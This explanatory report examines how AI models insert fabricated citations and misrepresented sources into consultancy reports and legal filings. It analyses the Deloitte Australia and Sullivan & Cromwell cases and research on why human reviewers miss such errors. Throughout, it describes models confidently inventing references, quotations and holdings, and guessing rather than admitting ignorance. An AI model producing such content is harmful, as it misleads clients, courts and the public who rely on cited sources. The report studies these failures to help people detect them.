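# Who catches AI errors in commissioned expert work, and why internal review misses them

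## What commissioned expert work is and what kinds of error AI puts into it

Commissioned expert work is writing that a client orders from a specialist and then relies on. For example, a ministry pays a consultancy to review a welfare programme and plans its reforms around the report. A company facing a lawsuit hires a law firm, which files a brief, a written argument to the judge citing the statutes and earlier decisions that favour the company. A professor takes a fee to serve as an expert witness and signs a declaration, a sworn statement of professional findings for the court. Most readers of these documents cannot redo the work themselves, so they rely on the cited sources and assume that somebody has read them.

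Language models such as ChatGPT now do part of the research and drafting, and some documents have reached their readers with references to works that do not exist. *Mata v. Avianca* made the problem famous in 2023, when a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of court cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Such errors have also embarrassed consultancies, including Deloitte over its 2025 report for the Australian government.

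In this report, the producer is the person or organisation that writes the document for a fee or salary, including a government body whose own staff write its reports. The client commissions the document, pays for it or relies on it. Internal review is every check the producer makes before delivering, filing or publishing the document. An outsider is anyone who checks the document without belonging to the producer, such as an opposing lawyer or a reporter. A hallucination is false content that a language model presents as fact. A fabricated citation is a hallucinated reference to a source that does not exist. A misrepresented source is a real source cited for something it does not say. A cite-check means looking up each cited source to confirm that it exists and supports the claim.

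Consultancies also publish reports that no client commissioned, mainly to advertise their expertise. *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full* (Hale, 2026) covers one such case, a KPMG report about AI that contained AI hallucinations. Errors damage the firm's reputation in both kinds of report, but no client specified, paid for or accepted this one. It is therefore weak evidence about how commissioned work is checked, and should be counted separately.

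### How a model produces a false reference

A language model writes one word fragment at a time, choosing each according to how likely it is to follow the text so far. It learns these likelihoods from an enormous body of text, in which references are among the most regular patterns: surnames, a year, a title made of the field's usual words, a journal and a volume number. The training text repeats the reference for a famous paper so often that the most likely fragments spell it out correctly. For an obscure paper, or a claim that no paper supports, the most likely fragments still form text that looks like a reference.

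In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), researchers asked the model GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing technique that sorts customers by how recently they bought, how often they buy and how much they spend. The answer included a 2010 article that does not exist, with four named authors, a plausible title about customer data and a correctly formatted journal entry. Nothing in the output distinguishes such an entry from a real one.

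Earlier research, as summarized in *PhantomBench* (2026), found that a model is more likely to fabricate information about concepts that appear less often in its training data. This is a particular problem for expert work, because clients tend to hire specialists for subjects on which little has been published.

Later training also pushes models to answer when they don't know. Developers tune a model on people's ratings of its answers, and *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this can penalise "I don't know" and reward a confident, well-formed reply. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues compare models to students in a hard exam. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a guess with a one-in-five chance of being right earns a fifth of a point on average, while admitting ignorance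 earns nothing. Developers optimise for tests of roughly this kind, so Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring. Dan Klein, a Berkeley computer scientist, described the systems as "plausibility engines", not "truth engines", in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026).

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) measured this kind of guessing in legal text. Models read 5,314 passages from US court opinions, each citing an earlier case, and had to choose which of several listed holdings (points of law a court decided) the cited case stood for. In 1,670 passages, Demir had removed the right holding, making "none of these" the correct answer. Six text-generating models, mostly small and cheap, still picked a holding in many of those passages, from 38% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 86% for GPT-4o-mini, a much older model from 2024. In legal writing,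 each of those picks would be a confident citation to the wrong authority.

### Where in the work the error gets in

AI errors most obviously enter during research, for example when a junior consultant asks a chatbot for studies on a topic and copies the list into the project notes. Tools that search a database of real documents before answering reduce these errors but do not eliminate them. Demir cites an evaluation in which commercial legal research tools of this type hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries.

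Drafting is a less visible source of error. A request for a finished section "with references" calls for citations wherever prose of that genre normally has them, whether or not anyone has found a source. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) offers a conjecture about why this may be getting worse in some settings. Developers now train models with search tools and reward them for grounding claims in what they retrieve, and the models keep citing when the tools are removed. The paper compared four pairs of older and newer models on mathematics questions, and in every pair the newer model produced more fabricated references per answer. In one pair, the share of references that were fabricated fell from 22.2% to 14.7%, but the newer model cited so many more that the number of fabricated ones still rose.

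Summarising produces a different error, in which the source is real but the model's summary changes its meaning. The summary may drop a condition or apply a finding about one group to everyone. Demir mentions filings that a federal court reviewed in October 2026. Their author admitted taking legal propositions from an AI tool in Westlaw, a large subscription legal database, without confirming them.

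People probably hand formatting over to AI without much thought because it looks like clerical work. But when a writer pastes in rough notes and asks for a tidy bibliography, the model fills the gaps, and the writer can end up with a false reference to a real source. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, tested a similar task by asking models to supply the missing reference in a biomedical passage. When a model gave a real paper with a working identifier, the journal was right 97.1% of the time, but the author list was right only 51.7% of the time. In the wrong lists, the first author was typically correct and the co-authors were invented. Another answer gave a real title on immunotherapy with an identifier that led to an economics paper.

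### Five classes of false citation

The most careful classification of these errors comes from law, where a citation has a fixed form and a judge may rule on whether it is false. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), a Princeton University study, derives five classes of error from real court filings. A US case citation gives the name of the case, then a reference such as "995 F.2d 348", which means page 348 of volume 995 of the Federal Reporter, second series. The table lists the classes from easiest to hardest to check.

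| Class | Example | What a check takes |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | A plaintiff in Nevada cited *Graham v. Nyquist* (1974). There is no such case. | One lookup in a database of cases |
| Mismatched case name | A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a Westlaw number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*. | A lookup, then comparing the name with the number |
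| Wrong page | The citation points to page 511 where the passage is on page 514 (an error the researchers planted). | Opening the decision in a copy that shows page numbers |
| Misquotation | A plaintiff in Colorado attributed to *Chambers v. NASCO* a sentence on courts' power to punish bad faith that is not in the decision. | Searching the full text for the exact words |
| Misrepresented content | A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule on what a defamation plaintiff must show. The decision contains no such rule. | Reading the decision and judging what it holds |

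The order assumes a reader with a good library. Many free copies of US decisions lack page numbers, so a reader without a subscription can find a wrong page number harder to catch than a false quotation. The automated checkers that Liu and colleagues tested also had the most trouble with wrong page numbers. One citation can also fall into several classes.

The first two classes in the table are fabricated citations, which a lookup exposes, while the other three are misrepresented sources, which a lookup makes seem sound. According to Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents*, a real case cited for the wrong proposition survives a search in KeyCite, Westlaw's service for checking a case's standing, and a quick skim may even confirm that the case concerns a related area of law. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes labels that Lexis, Westlaw's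 main rival, plans to attach to suspect cases. These labels match the Princeton classes except for the wrong page.

Reports and declarations cite studies more often than they cite court decisions, but the classes of error are nearly the same. For example, an identifier that leads to an unrelated paper is equivalent to a mismatched case name in a legal citation.

Some errors fall outside the scheme. Hicks describes research by Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, on AI-written briefs. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client did not need to give up, dropped good arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that a court had since set aside. A brief with these errors may cite only real cases, and a consultancy report can likewise rest on a wrong figure or a poor inference even when its bibliography has no errors.

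### How often models get references wrong

Liu and colleagues also tested eight generations of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 in late 2023 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025, each the default for free users at the time. They gave every model the same 92 prompts, which asked for legal documents like the ones that had got people into trouble in court. The documents contained more than 8,000 case citations, and the researchers looked up all of them in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free archive. They counted a citation as false if it matched no real case or if its name and number belonged to different cases.

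The early GPT-3.5 models got around 25% of their citations wrong by this standard. The best model from mid-2024, a version of GPT-4o, got 1.23% wrong. The rate then rose again, reaching 6.57% with GPT-5.1, and the difference is too large to attribute to chance. If errors were independent, about 22% of briefs with twenty citations would contain at least one false citation at the lower rate, and about 74% would at the higher rate. Real errors probably cluster, which would reduce both figures. The standard covers only the first two classes in the table, so the true rates of false citation were higher for every model.

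Newer models also put more citations in each document and drew on less famous cases. The typical case in GPT-3.5's documents had later been cited more than 500 times, compared with 105 times for one of the GPT-4o models. Lesser-known cases may strengthen the argument, but they take longer to verify.

Figures for models released since GPT-5.1 differ. Topaz and colleagues tested 26 models, five of them first released in 2026. Those five fabricated 35.3% of the references they were asked for and got every detail right in 31.8%. GPT-5.5 got every detail right in 48.1%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, largely because it declined to answer in 52.1% of cases; 21.3% of the answers it did give were fabricated. The test was harsh because the models had no web search, and 50 of the 69 passages came from published papers in which the missing reference had itself been fabricated,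 so a suitable paper may not always have existed. The 35.3% is therefore not directly comparable with the 6.57%.

*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) found nearly the opposite. Models from mid-2025 had returned a mixture of correct, garbled and invented references in a physics literature search. ChatGPT Pro 5.5 returned 40 papers that the human expert had not listed, and all 40 references were perfect, although the sample is small. ChatGPT can search the web and the models in the biomedical test could not, which probably explains much of the difference. If so, a producer's risk of fabricated citations now depends heavily on how its staff use the tool and much less on which model they use.

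### What the court record shows

The largest public collection of such errors is the AI Hallucination Cases database, which Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began in April 2025. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. The database held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

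Each entry in Charlotin's database is a decision in which a court or tribunal discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found, or at least implied, that a party had relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin leaves out mere allegations by the other side, but includes some decisions where AI use was alleged and never confirmed, which he calls a judgment call. Warnings count as well as punishments. The database does not try to cover every fake citation in court filings, and it excludes consultancy reports. Its coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easiest to access.

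In most entries, the people who filed the documents were representing themselves, so the work was not commissioned. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October and counted 1,492 US entries, of which 885 (about 59%) involved self-represented people and 587 (about 39%) involved lawyers. Worldwide, Hicks puts the number involving lawyers at more than 800. The lawyers' entries are the ones relevant to producers and clients, and in the US their number has risen each year. Vaquill found 4 for 2023, 14 for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for roughly the first nine months of 2026. Only 116 of the 587 record a professional sanction. Most do not record which tool the lawyer used. Where they do, ChatGPT is the most common, but roughly 30 to 40 entries name a product sold to lawyers.

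None of this gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings involved AI and went unchallenged. UNC Law Library notes that the record includes only people who got caught and whose court wrote about it. Charlotin thinks the number of cases is modest, all things considered.

The count has recently begun to fall. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. The last figure means little, because the quarter had more than five weeks to run and Charlotin adds decisions as he finds them. The decline over the three complete quarters is stronger evidence, and he largely credits better models and tools. That fits the physics result but seems at odds with the prediction by Liu and colleagues that the trend would not correct itself. Fewer invented cases may not mean fewer errors, however. In 933 of the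 2,203 matters that Demir found in the database in October, somebody had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. If AI errors are moving from the top of the table to the bottom, the database will include them only where a judge or an opposing lawyer has read the cited case closely enough to notice.

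## How a government report and a court motion passed their producers' checks

Producers rarely explain how a false citation got past them, but Deloitte Australia had to give some account to the department that had paid for its report, and the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had to give one to a judge. Their letters make it possible to trace the errors from one checkpoint to the next. Neither firm described its internal review in much detail, so parts of both reconstructions are inference.

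### Deloitte's review of the welfare compliance system

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the largely automated system that penalises people on unemployment benefits who miss appointments or fail to meet other obligations. The department wanted independent advice on whether the system behind the framework was working as intended. Deloitte delivered a Statement of Assurance dated 18 June 2025 and a final report dated 4 July. Willison (2025), in *Deloitte to pay money back to Albanese government after using AI*, reports a price of A$440,000.

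The department put the report on its website in July. On Friday 22 August a journalist sent the department a list of references that looked wrong. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary there, left Deloitte a phone message, then sent an email, and asked for an answer by the end of the day. The department released her emails and the letters that followed under freedom of information law (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, 2025).

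A welfare academic had alerted the journalist, whose list contained four works. Two were books supposedly by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the University of Sydney. Deloitte had cited one of them, *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State: A Study of Centrelink* (Centrelink is Australia's welfare payments service), on five pages. Both entries listed a real publisher, Federation Press, with a year and page numbers. Crawford confirmed that neither book exists, although she had written blog posts with similar titles and a 2017 book on the rule of law and the Australian constitution. The journalist also could not find an article, supposedly by Carolyn Adams, that Deloitte had cited from a 2012 issue of the *University of New South Wales Law Journal*.

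The remaining work was real. Terry Carney published an article on automation and social security in the *Journal of Social Security Law* in 2024, and Deloitte cited the correct author, year, journal, volume and issue but got the title wrong. Deloitte used the article to support a recommendation about building the software that enforces conditions on welfare payments in modules. According to the journalist, Carney in fact argues against attaching too many of these conditions.

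The report also misdescribed *Amato*, a 2019 Federal Court case in which the government conceded that an automated welfare debt was unlawful. It included a fabricated quotation from the judgment, as *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) describes. The error was worse because the report was a review of automated welfare decisions, and the government that commissioned it had been a party to the case.

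### Who could have caught the errors before publication

Deloitte later told the Department of Finance, which oversees government purchasing, that it had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a legal case for formatting purposes. It accepted that the tools had probably contributed to the errors. Whoever prepared the references was best placed to catch these errors, because comparing the output with the original notes would have shown what the tools had added. The invented books may have been based on Crawford's blog posts, which have similar titles, but this is conjecture.

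Formatting explains only part of the error. A tool that tidies references could replace the title of Carney's article, but it would not add the article as support for modular software. Either a person attached the article to that recommendation without reading it closely, or AI did more of the drafting than Deloitte described to Finance.

In its letters to the department, Deloitte described only the review it began after the errors came to light, not whatever review it carried out before delivery. A reviewer without legal training could have caught the invented works, because a search of the publisher's catalogue for either Crawford title would have found nothing. The account of *Amato* was on page 58, one of the five pages citing the Centrelink book, so a careful check of that page alone would have exposed two errors. Deloitte later corrected citations in the Statement of Assurance too,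 so its checks had failed on two deliveries, sixteen days apart.

The department had the next chance to check the report. Its contract tied the final instalment of the fee to a report that met professional quality standards, which gave it a formal occasion to judge the work. It evidently accepted the report, because Rishniw later had to ask for the money back. It also published the report under its own name. The released correspondence shows no sign that anyone at the department looked up a citation before publication.

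This is partly understandable, because the department had bought an assurance review and would have gained little from it if it had to redo the assurance itself. Rishniw wrote that the department had expected "the highest level of quality assurance" from Deloitte. But looking up twenty footnotes costs very little compared with a fee of A$440,000 and requires none of the expertise the department was paying for.

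The errors then stayed online until Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, noticed a book title that made no sense for its supposed author. The journalist's enquiry came seven weeks after the date on the report.

### What the department knew about the AI

After assessing a business case, the department had allowed Deloitte to use specific AI tools to help analyse the framework's computer code. Deloitte blamed the errors on other uses of AI, which it named to Finance on 2 September, after the press had reported on the references. According to Rishniw, Deloitte also acknowledged that it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI use.

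Deloitte also told Finance that it had advised the employment department of "the nature and cause of the errors". Rishniw rejected this in a letter dated 8 September. She wrote that Deloitte's staff had apologised immediately and confirmed that the problem was limited to poorly transcribed citations and references, but had never told the department that generative AI was the cause. She asked Deloitte to correct the statement to Finance in writing.

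The released file contains only Rishniw's side of this exchange, and Deloitte's letter to Finance appears there only as she quotes it. Deloitte's reply of 26 September does not address the point. Still, poor transcription is a strange explanation for the Crawford books, because nobody can transcribe a book that does not exist. The department should have questioned the explanation further, even in August.

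The corrected report discloses the AI use that the department had approved, but not the use that probably caused the errors, which readers can learn about only from the press or the released letters. Deloitte told the department that it had added a record of the "agreed use" of a tool based on a large language model, which the department licensed and hosted, in the technical part of the review. Paoli identifies the tool as Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models. Deloitte's list of changes contains nothing about using AI to complete citations or summarise *Amato*. The update note at the front of the new version, which Willison reproduces, refers to citations and reference list entries "which contained errors" and gives no cause.

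Better disclosure might have changed what happened in June and July. If the department had known that a language model had completed the footnotes, it would have had a specific reason to look some of them up. It might still not have done so, since it published the report without noticing that a judicial quotation in it was made up.

### Whether the findings survived

Deloitte said in both its letter and the published update note that the corrections did not affect the findings or recommendations. This is plausible for some of the report. For example, an engineer's finding that a program applies a rule incorrectly does not depend on whether a law book in the bibliography exists.

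The claim is harder to accept where the report relied on legal and academic sources. If Deloitte could remove a source without changing the conclusion, the source had not been supporting that conclusion, and readers had been wrong to treat the footnote as a reason to believe it. Rishniw raised this concern in her letter, writing that the errors risked undermining "the substance and credibility of the analysis and recommendations".

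Senator Barbara Pocock, the Australian Greens' public sector spokesperson, told the Australian Broadcasting Corporation that Deloitte had misquoted a judge and cited references that do not exist. She said a first-year university student would be in deep trouble for the same thing, and she wanted Deloitte to refund the whole fee. She was criticizing the standard of the work, and neither she nor Rishniw pointed to a particular finding that was false.

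Nobody outside Deloitte appears to have tested the findings, however. The firm called its review of the documents "independent", but its own Chief Risk Officer directed it. Rishniw had asked for a publishable statement explaining how Deloitte had verified the citations. The letter she received was headed "Confidential". It listed the types of change and named the officer in charge, but did not explain how the citations had been verified. A marked-up copy showing each correction came in a separate email with "Not for distribution" in the subject line.

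Rishniw had also asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11 including tax, a little over a fifth of the reported price, and Deloitte agreed. The corrected version went online in early October, about five weeks after the story broke.

### Sullivan & Cromwell's emergency motion

Sullivan & Cromwell's written safeguards were stricter than any that Deloitte described to its client. The firm has more than 900 lawyers and a reputation as one of the leading corporate firms in the United States. In 2026 it was representing the provisional liquidators of companies in the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. American prosecutors have charged the group's founder with running forced-labour compounds for online fraud. A court in the British Virgin Islands had appointed the liquidators to protect the companies' assets while it decided whether to wind the companies up, and they wanted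 a bankruptcy court in Manhattan to help them trace assets in the United States.

On 9 April Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion asking the court for protection and for power to demand documents before it decided the main application. Andrew Dietderich, a partner, learned on the evening of Thursday 16 April that the motion contained false citations. On Friday he telephoned the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, to thank its lawyers for pointing out the problem and to apologise. On Saturday he explained himself in a letter to the judge, Martin Glenn, and attached a list of corrections (Sullivan & Cromwell, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited, et al*, 2026).

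The list has 42 entries: 21 concern the motion, and the rest concern two sworn declarations and three further filings. Dietderich acknowledged that the motion contained AI hallucinations, but he thought people had wholly or partly caused some of its errors. He did not identify which ones. He did not attribute any of the errors in the other filings to AI.

Searching for the case name would not reveal most of the errors in the motion. The Star's *AI 'hallucinations' created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026) reports that some were seemingly imagined passages from real cases. For example, the motion quoted the decision in *Team Systems International* as describing conduct that had "obscured the disposition of estate assets". The corrected quotation is that a party "may move or conceal assets", which makes a similar point but describes a risk rather than something that had already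 happened. The motion also cited *Iovate Health Sciences* in three paragraphs, each time with a page number slightly too low.

The most serious error concerned whether a statute gave the judge the power to do what the motion asked. The motion asked Glenn for an *ex parte* order, one that a judge makes without first giving the other side notice. It quoted section 1519(b) of the Bankruptcy Code as permitting the court to grant relief "on an ex parte basis". Boies Schiller's clients objected that the Code does not say this, and Sullivan & Cromwell deleted the sentence.

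At that first stage, the liquidators were asking for an order without notice, which the court would have made before any opponent had a reason to read the citations. This would have bypassed the review by opponents that eventually caught the errors.

### What the firm had in place

Lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell get access to generative AI only after completing two training modules, and the firm tracks completion. The training warns about fabricated cases and inaccurate quotations, reviews what happened to lawyers in earlier incidents, and instructs staff to "trust nothing and verify everything". The office manual requires lawyers to independently check every answer and citation from an AI program. Failing to do so breaches firm policy.

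Dietderich told the judge that people preparing the motion had not followed the AI policies. He did not say which policy he meant, although the duty to verify is the obvious candidate. If the access controls worked as he described them, a lawyer who used AI on the motion either completed the training and disregarded it or used a tool outside the firm's system. More training might help in one case but would do little in the other. The letter does not identify the tool or the person who used it.

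The firm also has general rules for reviewing legal citations, whatever their origin, and that review should have caught the errors. Dietderich wrote that it missed them too. A Reuters report in Insurance Journal calls it a secondary review. He did not tell the judge who did the review or whether they had opened the cited cases.

Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us For All These* (2026) describes the traditional method at large firms, in which a junior lawyer prints out the cases and checks the document against them line by line, and a more senior colleague then repeats the check. The *Team Systems* quotation could hardly have survived two people looking for it in the decision. Most likely, nobody checked the whole motion this way, perhaps because it was an emergency filing, although Dietderich did not offer haste as an excuse.

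The firm blames some of the errors on people. For example, the declaration by Paul Pretlove, one of the liquidators, referred readers to the wrong paragraphs of another declaration in the same case. A reviewer could have checked those references against the other declaration without a legal database. If the firm is right that AI did not cause these mistakes, its citation review was also missing ordinary errors, and rules about AI would not have fixed the review.

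The two kinds of error may not be so easy to tell apart. Pretlove's declaration cited reports by Amnesty International and the United Nations human rights office on scam compounds. Above the Law treats the errors in these citations as slips in style, but the firm's corrections replaced the whole subtitle of each report and left the main title alone. Half-correct references like these are typical of language models, and Deloitte's version of the Carney article looks somewhat similar. A person working from memory could make the same mistake, so the subtitles don't show whether AI was used. They do suggest that it is difficult for a firm to certify afterwards which errors a machine made.

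### Who else read the motion

Pretlove was both a client and a witness, and his declaration accounts for ten of the 42 entries. Andrew Chissick, the liquidators' expert on British Virgin Islands law, signed a declaration that accounts for seven more. Both men were well placed to notice mistakes in their own declarations but had little chance of spotting an invented passage from an American bankruptcy decision. They were relying on Sullivan & Cromwell to get that sort of thing right.

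Judge Glenn had the motion for a week before Dietderich learned of the errors. One correction concerned *Oak and Fort*, a case Glenn could be expected to know because its docket number carries his initials. Dietderich credited Boies Schiller with finding the errors, and nothing in his letter suggests that the judge or his staff had raised them.

Boies Schiller's lawyers had a motive that none of the earlier readers shared, because every false citation weakened the case against their clients. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026) reports that earlier in 2026, lawyers from Boies Schiller had themselves apologised for hallucinated content in a lawsuit against Amazon. A lawyer at another firm on the same side had used generative AI, and the Boies Schiller lawyers had failed to catch the errors. These are only two incidents, and probably involved different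 people, but the firm missed errors in a document it was filing and later found them in one it was challenging, which counts against the idea that internal review fails for lack of skill.

Between Thursday evening and Saturday afternoon, Sullivan & Cromwell re-read the motion and all its other filings in the case and produced the list of 42 corrections. The firm had the staff and databases to do this before 9 April, but it searched thoroughly for errors only after it knew there were some.

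### What happened to the motion

Sullivan & Cromwell filed a corrected motion on the same Saturday, with a copy marking every change. Glenn ruled for the liquidators on 23 April, the day after a hearing, in *Memorandum Opinion Granting Provisional Relief*, without mentioning the AI errors or any sanction. The firm stayed on the case, and the court formally recognised the British Virgin Islands proceedings on 11 June, as the firm announced in *S&C Represents Joint Provisional Liquidators of Prince Group in Global Recovery Efforts* (2026).

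A judge heard the objections, considered the corrected motion and gave his own reasons, which is better evidence that the errors did not matter to the result than Deloitte's assurance about its findings. He relied partly on the 2016 ruling in *Soundview Elite*. The original motion had cited the case with the volume, pages and date of a 2014 decision, and the firm's corrections replaced these with the 2016 reference. The liquidators' position therefore had proper legal support even when the motion cited it wrongly.

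Glenn's ruling does not show that the errors were harmless, because opposing lawyers had already forced the firm to correct the text he ruled on. Above the Law argues that the liquidators lost a couple of weeks while trying to recover money for fraud victims. That estimate seems too high, since the ruling came two weeks after the original filing and five days after the corrections, and the other side was contesting the motion on several grounds unrelated to citations. But the court, the opponents and the firm all had to spend time on the errors that they would otherwise have spent on the substance of an emergency application.

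The two producers also differed in how much they revealed. Within two days, Sullivan & Cromwell put a paragraph-by-paragraph list of its errors on the public record and called them "hallucinations". Deloitte took five weeks, did not publish its itemised corrections and did not mention AI in its public explanation of the errors. Court procedure probably explains this difference more than character does, because a lawyer who corrects a motion has to show the judge and the opponent what has changed, whereas a consultancy can replace the file.

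### The checkpoints side by side

| Checkpoint | Deloitte's report | Sullivan & Cromwell's motion |
|---|---|---|
| Person using the AI tool | Had AI complete citations and summarise a case, and let invented details through | Did not follow the firm's AI policies, which required independent checking of all output |
| Producer's review before delivery | Missed invented books that a catalogue search would have exposed; Deloitte did not describe this review to the department | Missed false quotations and ordinary clerical errors; the firm did not say who reviewed what |
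| Telling the client about AI | Deloitte did not follow its own policy; the department knew only about the code analysis | Dietderich did not say whether the liquidators knew |
| Client | Accepted the report, paid the final instalment and published it | One liquidator signed a declaration with errors of its own; he was poorly placed to check US case law |
| Official reader | None before publication, apart from the client | The judge had the motion for a week, with no sign that he had noticed the errors |
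| Outsider | A legal scholar recognised a false title and alerted the press, about seven weeks after the report's date | Opposing lawyers found errors within about a week of filing |

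## Why reviewers inside the organisation miss the errors

Neither Deloitte nor Sullivan & Cromwell explained how its internal review had failed. The best evidence comes from studies in medicine and aviation, where researchers planted errors and counted how many people noticed them, and from sworn statements in which lawyers at other firms had to describe their own reviews.

### Reading for the argument

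A partner reviewing a colleague's report usually checks whether the argument holds together and whether the client can follow it. A fabricated citation passes both checks because it looks like any other reference and its title suits the sentence it supports. The reviewer can discover the problem only by looking up the source.

The closest experiments come from medical journals, which send manuscripts to outside experts before publication. Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a journal had already accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who sent back a report commented on an average of two. Having to sign their reports did not affect how many weaknesses reviewers found, and neither did knowing who had written the paper.

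*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a larger test at the BMJ, a British medical journal. The researchers sent 607 reviewers the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors in method. On the first paper, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the major errors, or 29%. Some reviewers then received training, face to face or from a self-taught package, but it had little effect. Reviewers found an average of 2.71 major errors in the second paper and 3.0 in the third. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

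These reviewers were looking for faults in study design, which take expertise to see. Finding a fabricated citation takes only a lookup, so a reviewer who checks the references could find far more than 29% of the fabricated ones, but one who doesn't will find almost none. The journal reviewers were also freer to criticise, because they did not work with the authors and had been asked to find fault. An internal reviewer is often checking a colleague's work against a deadline.

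The BMJ results suggest that reviewers' expectations affect which errors they catch. The error they spotted most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper had spotted it, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. Spotting the error may have led them to reject the paper, or they may have read more closely because they already distrusted it. If the second explanation is even partly right, internal review is at a disadvantage, because most documents that reach it are going to be approved.

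### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, was a concern in aviation long before chatbots existed. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes experiments with students using a simplified flight simulator. A computer aid signalled when to respond to events shown on gauges and a map. The students knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes, while the gauges and map were always accurate.

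In one experiment, 40 students monitored gauges and a map with an automated aid, and another 40 did so without it. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Yet over the whole session, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89% of events, compared with 84% for those without it. Relying on the aid usually worked, which is probably why people find it hard to stop when the aid is wrong.

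Skitka then tested whether a second person would help by comparing 48 two-person crews with 48 people working alone. The crews did no better on either kind of error. Both crew members were responsible for watching the instruments, but the second also had to solve multiplication problems, to simulate a co-pilot's other duties. A senior lawyer reviewing a brief between other jobs is in a similar position.

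The same experiment gave three groups different training. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions, another that they must, and the third also learned about automation bias and the specific errors it causes. On average, the groups followed 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, respectively. Only the third group's average differed reliably from the others. Displaying "Verify" beside each instruction made no difference.

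This is discouraging for policies that only tell staff to verify everything. Sullivan & Cromwell's training, which warned about earlier incidents, was closer to the instruction that helped. But even the best-trained participants followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

Warnings about chatbots have had similarly mixed results, according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. Researchers at Boston University warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. The warning about sources made students significantly more likely to verify the summaries. The warning about mathematics had no significant effect, partly because some students already trusted the tool's mathematical ability. Some also said they checked less because of the time limit, which the researchers had set to imitate real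 deadlines.

Making people answerable for the result doesn't reliably help either. When Mosier, Skitka and Heers made professional pilots accountable in a flight simulation, their performance did not change significantly. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but the researchers made this comparison afterwards, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. The journal reviewers who had to sign their reports did no better than the anonymous ones. Court rules rely heavily on the signature of the lawyer who files a document, but these results suggest that a signature alone doesn't make people check more carefully.

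Some of the pilots also "remembered" seeing cues that had not been there. Something similar may have happened in *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, a case described in Willkie's *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (2025). An expert witness for Anthropic used the company's own model, Claude, to format the citations in her declaration, and it falsified one. Anthropic said that a manual citation check had missed the mistake, and the court asked how an error like that could survive such a check. Perhaps nobody did the check properly. The reviewer may also have looked at the citation, seen what they expected to see and honestly remembered having verified it.

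### Professionals with faulty AI advice

Recent medical trials test experts in their own field, who might not behave like students in a simulator. In an experiment described in the review *Augmentation or erosion*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A senior reviewer therefore offers more protection than a junior one, but still much less than a firm might hope.

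Training in AI did not prevent physicians from being misled in a trial reported in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions that one group saw, and that group's diagnostic scores were significantly lower. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may still have reduced the harm.

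The trial closest to the problem of false references is *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). In it, 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions. After answering alone, they saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could then change their own answer. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

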